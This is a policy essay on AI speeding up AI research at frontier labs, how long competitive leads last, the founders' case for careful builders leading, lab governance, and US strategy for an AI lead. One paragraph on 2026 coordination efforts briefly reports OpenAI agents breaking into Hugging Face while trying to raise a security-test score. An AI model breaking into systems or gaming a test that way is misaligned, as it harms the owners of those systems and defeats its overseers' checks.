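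Kwa, a METR researcher, examined what the eightfold rise in code implies for research. If coding had been half the job and every project needed the other half in fixed proportion, even instant coding could only have doubled output. The eightfold rise suggests either that staff can substitute code for other kinds of work or that much of the extra code has little value. Kwa's colleagues disagree among themselves about the right model.

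Researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work with AI are also inconclusive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thought this was too high. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, though they believed it had made them faster. By early 2026, METR thought AI probably did speed programmers up, but it had only weak evidence of how much.

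The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing, staffing and unreleased models. It relied partly on an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. The figures below, from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), compare recent progress with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

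| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
| Growth in Anthropic's index scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

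Outsiders can't check the central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Some evidence suggests that the company's earlier public account understated the speedup. In August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that account added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

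Doubling the overall rate of progress would take much more than double the research labour, according to Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If total growth doubles while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must supply three times as much as before. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so in a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour. Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, and raises the present figure to perhaps ten because the easy discoveries are made first.

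A tenfold speedup is hard to believe, since it would be like giving each researcher ten working days for every one that passes. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, but such reports have been unreliable in the past. Anyone who doubts the tenfold figure also has reason to doubt either that AI has caused most of the acceleration or that progress has doubled.

The required speed-up is smaller if better algorithms produced most of the earlier growth in capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, from December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. If algorithms supplied 80% of the earlier growth, for example, they would have to improve only 2.25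 times as fast to double the overall pace. In Cotra's model, that takes about five times the labour, which is more consistent with what people at the company describe.

By contrast, Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International covered in late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

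Something may have changed in a month, but an internal measurement deserves more weight than a remark to a journalist. Google's October finding also shows that having AI write the code doesn't automatically speed up the science. Anthropic may use its models better, or its figures may overstate its progress. METR considered a similar explanation for why the estimate fell to 1.4 once other developers' models were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth. AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic substantially, but it is much less clear that the same has happened everywhere.

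### Whether a lead lasts

If the leading labs were pulling away, the gap between their models and everyone else's would be growing. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a good test because the best ones come from Chinese labs with less compute than the American leaders. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, from December 2026, put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on sale. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the same benchmark index, shows the gap shrinking from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Anthropic's 2023 prediction has been wrong so far, because other labs matched most of the best models of 2025 and 2026 within months.

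Other measurements put the leaders further ahead. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026, up from three in an earlier estimate. In October it put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train for. The models may therefore differ more in ordinary use than on public tests.

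The gap in time can also shrink much more than the gap in ability. If the pace of progress has doubled, three months today is worth six months at the old pace, so a gap that fell from ten months to three would have fallen only from ten to six in terms of progress. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models that labs use internally.

Compute probably does the most to preserve a lead. A rival that learns about a new technique still needs chips to test it, train a model with it and serve the model to customers. Todd (2026) points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue pays for more compute, so commercial success helps fund further research. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithms have driven most of the recent gains.

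But compute can also help a follower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a lab whose methods were three months out of date could match the leader by using about 1.6 times as much compute. If its methods were six months out of date, it would need about 2.4 times as much. A follower that couldn't afford the extra compute would have to wait until it learned the newer methods.

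Developers also learn from customers' use of their models, which shows them where agents fail and which results people accept. This advantage is limited because the main labs don't train on business customers' data by default, and secrecy matters more. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks it knows things its competitors don't.

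Such knowledge leaks because once a lab shows that something is possible, others know where to look, even if the lab publishes no details. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open model with similar abilities, in January 2025. The gap between open and closed models was then about as narrow as it has ever been.

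Labs can also learn from a competitor's product by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this with Claude. Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs, and California law generally doesn't let employers stop them from joining a competitor. A rival's engineers can also pay to use the leader's coding agent, like any other customer, to help with their own research.

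A short lead still has value because customers pay well for work that cheaper models can't do yet, as Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, also observes. A lab can earn a great deal from being three months ahead, as long as it maintains that lead.

Full automation could change this, because a lab might then produce new ideas faster than others could copy them. But automation might not favour the lab that gets there first. Anthropic expects that once AI can do all the research, the pace will depend entirely on compute and on how efficiently AI systems use it. The advantage would then go to whoever owned the most chips. Google, which designs its own chips, could reach full automation some months after Anthropic and still overtake it.

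### How the belief affects what labs do now

A lab that expects to automate research has a reason to use its chips for experiments rather than rent them to customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which only about $2 billion went to running models for users. Much of the rest paid for experiments, and OpenAI's planned AI research intern would need an enormous amount of compute of its own. Heavy research spending doesn't prove that a lab believes in recursive self-improvement, since the lab would need a better product next year anyway. Outsiders also know little about how labs divide their research compute. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment.

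Researchers' pay has risen for related reasons. In 2025 Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years, after he turned down half as much. Such offers are easier to understand given the cost of computing. If a lab spends $20 billion a year on compute, a researcher who makes its use 1% more efficient saves the lab $200 million a year.

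Meta's four-year offers would have been poor value if it had been certain that AI would replace its researchers by 2027. It more likely thought that the few people with good judgment about what to try were the scarcest input at the time, which fits Anthropic's account of what its models still do badly. Hiring from a competitor also deprives the competitor of that person, so a lab might pay a researcher well above what their work is worth to it.

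Labs also use new models themselves before selling them, which gives them weeks or months with an assistant their rivals can't rent or distil. Anthropic's charts of its engineers' output mark the date when staff got access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models to Anthropic's data raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. A delay doesn't by itself show that a lab plans to pull ahead, because holding a model back also costs revenue, and developers need time to test a model or may think it too dangerous to sell.

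Competition can distort what labs research as well as how fast they work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes "an existential race to capture market share" that skews the industry's research spending. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the problem, but the incentive is easy to see. A lab that expects the leader to keep everything will favour research that brings the next model sooner, and researchers have used formal models of races to study how much safety such a lab would give up for speed.

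In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". In Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses the company of warning the public about the danger while describing the same work to investors as its "competitive advantage". Anthropic argues that a pause by one lab would mostly change who was in front, and says it would expect to slow down if other leading labs verifiably did the same.

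How much a lab would lose by pausing alone depends on how long leads last. If the first lab to automate AI research would stay ahead permanently, a three-month pause could give that lead to a rival. But if followers keep catching up in about three months, as they have so far, the lab that paused would lose three months of sales and some customers, and could then catch up the same way.

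## Public benefit and the argument that careful builders should lead

The people who run the frontier labs usually say they are building superhuman AI because it could cure most diseases and make everyone richer. They rarely cite profit. Several add that someone will build it anyway, so it should be someone careful. The hope of cures could justify almost any lab, but only this second argument explains why people who fear the technology would found companies to build it.

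### What the founders promise

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the most detailed case for the benefits. He imagines millions of copies of a very capable AI, each able to work alone on a research project for weeks. He predicts that within five to ten years of its arrival, biology would advance as far as human biologists alone would take it in 50 to 100 years.

Amodei's estimate depends on the claim that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, arguably drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that a shortage of ingenuity is the main limit on progress, and guesses that AI could make such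 discoveries at least ten times as often. He is more doubtful that it could make them a hundred times as often, because cells take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of others. He suggests that a century's progress might end most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and extend the human lifespan to 150 years.

CRISPR is weaker evidence than it looks, because discoveries that only needed a clever idea are easy to identify in hindsight, while clever ideas that failed for lack of data are mostly forgotten. But even tripling the usual rate of discovery would be a huge gain for patients.

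Other leaders have made shorter and vaguer promises. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talked about curing disease on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025. Altman (2025) published *The Gentle Singularity* that June, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote the letter *Personal Superintelligence* in July. Mustafa Suleyman, who set up Microsoft's superintelligence team, wrote *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November.

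| Leader | Promise | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Cures for most physical and mental illness, faster growth in poor countries | 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI", which he thought could come as early as 2026 |
| Altman | AI that finds new insights | 2026 |
| | Robots that do physical tasks | 2027 |
| | Abundant intelligence and energy | 2030s |
| Hassabis | An end to disease | Perhaps by about 2035 |
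| Zuckerberg | A superintelligent assistant that helps each person pursue their own goals | No date, though he calls the rest of the 2020s decisive |
| Suleyman | Expert medical diagnosis for everyone | Within two or three years |
| | Cheap, plentiful clean energy | Before 2040 |

Altman says developers should first solve alignment, making AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. In a September 2025 post, Altman argued for far more computing power because ten gigawatts might cure cancer or tutor every student on earth, and nobody should have to choose. A few lines later he called more compute "the literal key to increasing revenue".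 He may well believe both arguments, since the same data centres serve either purpose.

Hassabis has the best scientific record of the five. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold is a specialised system, so its success is also an argument for building narrow scientific tools instead of general superintelligence. Suleyman partly agrees, since he favours systems aimed at particular problems, with limits on their autonomy. Amodei counters that analysing data is only a small part of a biologist's work. He wants an AI that also chooses the experiments, directs the people or robots who carry them out and invents new methods, which would require very general abilities.

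Altman's prediction for 2026 came true. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The researcher Sophie Huiberts wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI released an AI-made solution to one of the two big open problems in optimisation that same month. The solution is a method for linear programming, a technique businesses use for planning and scheduling. The number of steps it takes doesn't grow with the length of the numbers involved. In biology, Claude helped identify the enzyme system described earlier.

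None of these results has been used to treat a patient, and a new drug must still go through years of trials. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company Hassabis founded in 2021, had hoped to begin human trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the target to the end of 2026. This slow pace fits Amodei's own account of what would hold AI back.

Amodei says he usually writes about risks rather than benefits because he thinks market forces will deliver most of the benefits whatever he does, while people's choices can still greatly change the risks. If he is right, the cures would arrive without Anthropic, perhaps a little later. Even a small delay would matter, because about 60 million people die each year, mostly from disease, and bringing a cure for most diseases forward by one month could save millions of them. But that is a reason to hurry, which is hard to reconcile with being careful,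 so for Amodei the main reason for Anthropic to exist has to be safety.

### The argument for taking part

The safety argument for building a dangerous technology has four steps:

1. Somebody will build superhuman AI soon, whatever any one group decides.
2. Who builds it will affect how well it turns out.
3. Only those at the frontier can do much to shape the rules, the industry's habits and the safety research.
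4. A careful group should therefore compete at the frontier.

DeepMind's founders worried about the dangers of AI from the start. In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg ranked AI as the number one risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders reportedly obtained promises of an ethics board and a ban on military use.

OpenAI began partly as a response to that purchase. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, he would rather Google were not the first to succeed. OpenAI added the third step of the argument to these two in its 2018 charter, writing that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough.

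Amodei and several colleagues then left OpenAI, partly over how it was handling safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some dangers might appear only in very capable models, so researchers needed such models to study those dangers.

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The argument that careful builders should lead appeals to people who trust themselves more than the current leaders. Several of these founders may be careful, but they can't all be the most careful, and each new lab added a competitor.

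OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. A company that wanted only to win would have little reason to offer this. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival shared its values and how close it was, and would negotiate the terms case by case. Anthropic, which was founded on safety and now has some of the strongest models in the world, is the obvious candidate, but the two companies are still competing hard. OpenAI could say that Anthropic is not close enough or not safe enough, and outsiders would have no way to prove it wrong.

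### Whether the premises hold

The claim that somebody will soon build superhuman AI is much stronger now than in 2015, when few organisations were trying. OpenAI helped make it true by releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, which led Google's management to declare a "code red" and persuaded investors to fund many more competitors. Followers are now about three months behind the leaders, so if any one lab stopped, it would barely delay the technology. The claim fails for a joint decision, because governments or the leading labs acting together could delay the technology a good deal more.

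Who builds superhuman AI matters a great deal if the danger is that somebody will use it to seize power. But if the danger is that nobody will be able to control it, a careful builder helps only by knowing how to make it safe or by being willing to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because they think no current developer knows how to make it safe. A less pessimistic reader might still expect a careful lab to test for longer and notice trouble sooner, which would help somewhat even with imperfect methods.

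Some evidence supports the third step. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. They might have done so anyway, since the British government was asking companies for safety policies before its summit that November. Outsiders have influence too. Geoffrey Hinton drew far more attention to AI risk after he left Google in 2023, and METR studies frontier models without building any. But METR needs the labs' permission to see unreleased models, so being at the frontier does help.

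The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the four steps, that a careful group will stay careful while it competes. Competing is expensive, and Anthropic has to keep customers and investors happy to pay for the next model. It spent over $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026 and about $9.7 billion on compute for research and development alone, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026). Anthropic told investors that frontier capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" in its culture, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. That is sometimes true, since customers want a model that follows instructions. If it were always true, careless labs would lose in the market and nobody would need a special company to protect the mission.

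Critics also object that every careful entrant speeds up the race, leaving less time to make the technology safe. A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on:

reduction in risk = total risk × chance that the careful lab builds the decisive system × share of the risk it removes

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the careful lab has a 25% chance of building the system that matters, and its care would halve the danger. Its entry then reduces the risk by 1.25 percentage points. If each lost month of preparation adds 0.1 points to the risk, the lab does more good than harm unless it speeds up the technology by more than about a year. If its care would remove only a tenth of the danger, the reduction is 0.25 points, and a speed-up of two and a half months cancels it. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

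Defenders reply that one more lab hardly changes the pace, because several others are doing the same work. That is plausible today, but it weakens the other half of their case, because one lab among five is also less likely to build the decisive system. They can answer that rivals copy good safety practices, so a careful lab can make other labs' models safer too. But rivals also copy good products. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI and Google had both released similar command-line tools by the end of June.

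On balance, the argument is a decent reason for a careful researcher to work at an existing frontier lab. It was a weaker reason to found one when the field was small, because a new lab could then change the field's pace much more.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark, who wrote the post with Marina Favaro of the company's research arm, compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), Anthropic thought a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but saw little point in pausing alone.

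The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to agree. Each would also need credible evidence that the others had slowed down. Anthropic loosely modeled the idea on arms-control agreements covering intermediate-range missiles, though Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* found it short on specifics. A pause would be harder to verify than those agreements, under which inspectors could count missiles, because a lab can train a model on the same kind of chips it uses to serve customers.

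Support for coordination grew that summer. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, while trying to score higher on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that Altman later said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt.

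Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as confirming that the company won't slow down alone. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the rest of the industry to take part in any further steps. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the June post was "a genuine call to slow down".

A sincere lab and a cynical one could both promise to slow down if everyone else did, because that condition may never be met. Their efforts to bring it about should differ more than their promises. A lab that admits inspectors gives up some secrecy and lets others check its claims, which is better evidence of sincerity than a blog post. Admitting inspectors still requires much less sacrifice than pausing. Researchers have tried to model what happens when only one lab pauses.

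### What the founders wrote to one another

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case made many of the founders' private messages public. These messages are better evidence of motive than essays, since the writers weren't addressing the public. But each side released the messages that helped it, so the record is selective.

The fear of rivals was real. In a February 2016 message not meant for customers or investors, Musk told his co-founders that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because he thought it had a "one mind to rule the world" philosophy.

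The founders feared one another as well. By 2017 they had concluded that a non-profit couldn't raise enough money to compete with Google, and they were negotiating over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board, and the job of chief executive. In September Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He pointed out that they had started OpenAI to prevent Hassabis from creating an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to let Musk become a dictator. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying, and he left its board the next year.

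In a private diary from 2017, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI has said that Musk's lawyers quoted the diary out of context. Wanting a billion dollars is compatible with wanting AGI to go well, and the diary suggests that Brockman thought about both.

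The messages are uncomfortably consistent with the safety argument. Each founder saw the danger of someone else having too much power and found it easier to imagine using it responsibly himself. Their concern for safety need not have been a cover for ambition, since someone who honestly believes that the wrong person might control AGI has a strong motive to want control.

The three-week trial in Oakland did not settle these questions. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose and enriching themselves. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors rejected his claims because he had filed them too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). They found that he had known of the restructuring plans by 2021 (Ars Technica, 2026, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*), and the time limit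 for claiming a breach of charitable trust was three years. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it at once. The jurors did not rule on whether the founders had misused his donations or broken their promises (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*).

Musk said he would appeal. His own motives were also disputed, since he had founded a competitor the year before he sued. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyers called the case a tactic to slow a rival, which Musk denied.

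### Who can overrule the mission

Founders who don't trust one another's good intentions can try to bind themselves by law. OpenAI first tried a non-profit board with full control and no duty to make money. In November 2023 that board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they couldn't keep him out without risking the loss of most of the staff.

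OpenAI had also capped its investors' returns, so that any profit above the cap would go to the non-profit. It removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold. But it gave up its right to all profit above the cap, which would have been worth more if OpenAI ever came to dominate the economy.

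The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove all the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there, also obtained a promise that directors would consider only the mission when deciding safety and security matters. But almost the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. Tom's Hardware observed that Musk's defeat removed the most prominent legal threat to the arrangement.

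Anthropic divided power between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The general shareholder vote elects the other three, and the founders' single special share carries 50.1% of that vote, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Ordinary shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders when the founders agree. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, but their shares have no general vote. They have some leverage as suppliers because Anthropic needs their chips.

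The founders' control doesn't depend on their wealth. Each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, each founder's shares were worth about $21 billion, and a founder who kept the pledge would retain about $4 billion. Giving the shares away would not reduce the special share's votes. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the special share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. It lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

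The trust is weaker than its majority of board seats suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they mainly act by choosing directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. He also describes the trustees as a good governance body rather than a safety body. They include Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, and the head of a global health charity. The trustees choose their own successors and must give notice to a board committee that includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the agreement governing the trust wasn't public before the listing, so outsiders couldn't see how shareholders might dissolve the trust.

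These arrangements protect Anthropic's founders from investors who want faster profits, but they do much less to stop the founders themselves from departing from the mission, especially if the staff side with them, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman.

| Company | Who elects the board | Legal duty to a stated public purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust elects four directors and the founders' share normally decides the other three | Yes |
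| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | No |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together hold just over half of the votes | No |
| Microsoft | Ordinary shareholders | No |

Founder control is common. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. It is much rarer for a body with no financial stake to elect most of the board. DeepMind's founders wanted something similar and asked Google for more independence for years, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In February 2025, Google also dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons.

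An ordinary company can still be careful, because American courts give directors wide freedom to decide what serves shareholders in the long run, and avoiding a catastrophe would certainly qualify. Becoming a public benefit corporation gives directors more room to put safety ahead of profit, but it doesn't force them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance between profit and purpose, so members of the public whom the company harms can't sue on those grounds. Shareholders with enough votes can also end the company's public benefit status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, which Musk had set up as a public benefit corporation, had dropped that status by May 2024, the year he sued OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

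## Why the United States government wants the lead

US officials expect advanced AI to strengthen the armed forces and intelligence agencies, speed up economic growth and make other countries rely on American technology. They also fear what China would do with the same advantages. Growth would make Americans richer whatever happened in China, but military power depends on being stronger than rivals, so US policy tries to slow Chinese labs as well as speed up American ones.

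### The official case for a race

The most explicit official call for superhuman AI came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as AI that would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which most people would call superintelligence. All 12 of them voted for the report.

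The commissioners wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted AI supplies to have a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the US defence purchasing system. Suppliers must fill DX orders before others, so a government project could have received chips ahead of other customers. The commissioners did not say how much funding they wanted or who would control the finished system.

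They argued that the country leading in key technologies, especially those with a first-mover advantage, will tip the balance of power and gain the economic benefits for decades. In their key findings on AI, they put the United States ahead in advanced chips, cloud computing and models, described China's success as mixed, and identified no Chinese project to build AGI. Their case for hurrying therefore rested mostly on AGI's potential value, with little evidence that China was about to build it.

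*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, begins with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Officials expected the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and to gain both economically and militarily. The plan covers 30 policy areas, including faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI and tighter chip controls. It includes no government project to build AGI, and instead leaves private companies to build the models while the government removes obstacles. The plan's goals are nonbinding, according to *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery.

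### What Trump has ordered and what it costs

The closest thing to a Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) justifies it by citing "a race for global technology dominance". *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the administration called it comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The energy secretary must use the national laboratories to build a shared research system, according to the University of Washington's *WH Launches Genesis Mission for AI* (2025). The system will include a "closed-loop" platform, which generally means an AI proposes an experiment, equipment runs it, and the AI uses the result to choose the next one.

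The announced funding is much smaller than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that in October the Energy Department announced $159 million for larger projects and $96 million for early-career researchers. Anthropic spent about 38 times that total on research computing in the first half of 2026. The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by 1945, or more than $30 billion in today's money.

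These awards are only part of Genesis, which funded 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also contributed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). It is unclear how much of the government's own money is new. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the mission's head, Darío Gil, disputed claims that his office was diverting other research funds to Genesis.

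Trump set out the current strategy for the military and intelligence agencies in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The goal is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage". He gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers, and 90 days to plan secure computing facilities and a range for testing AI. The Pentagon also had to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The agencies wanted a lead over China, but their staff had less advanced models than the public did, and Trump told them to close that gap.

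The memo also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system the military depends on. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude had made this a practical worry. The memo has no budget, so its orders depend on money from Congress. A classified annex covers the sensitive questions.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and keep the United States in the lead. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) explains that Trump has been trying to rebrand all AI as "super intelligence", so the name does not imply a project to build superintelligence. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries among its members. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities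 and on the government's responsibility for it.

The Super Intelligence Force's 120-day period began on 15 October, so the report is due in mid-February 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At their first meeting, the members commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers but discussed no new laws or rules. One of the leaders is building a system for labs to report hacks and other incidents, and the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports. But the accord that AI executives had signed at the White House in September was voluntary, and the leaders did not explain how they would punish a company that ignored it.

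### What officials expect to gain

| Expected gain | How better AI would provide it | Does it require China to have less? |
|---|---|---|
| Military power | Faster planning and targeting, more capable autonomous weapons | Yes |
| Intelligence and cyber operations | Finding weaknesses in networks and codes, sorting intercepted material | For attack, yes; for defence, no |
| Economic growth | Cheaper work, faster research | No |
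| Standards and allies' dependence | Other countries build on American chips and models | Yes |

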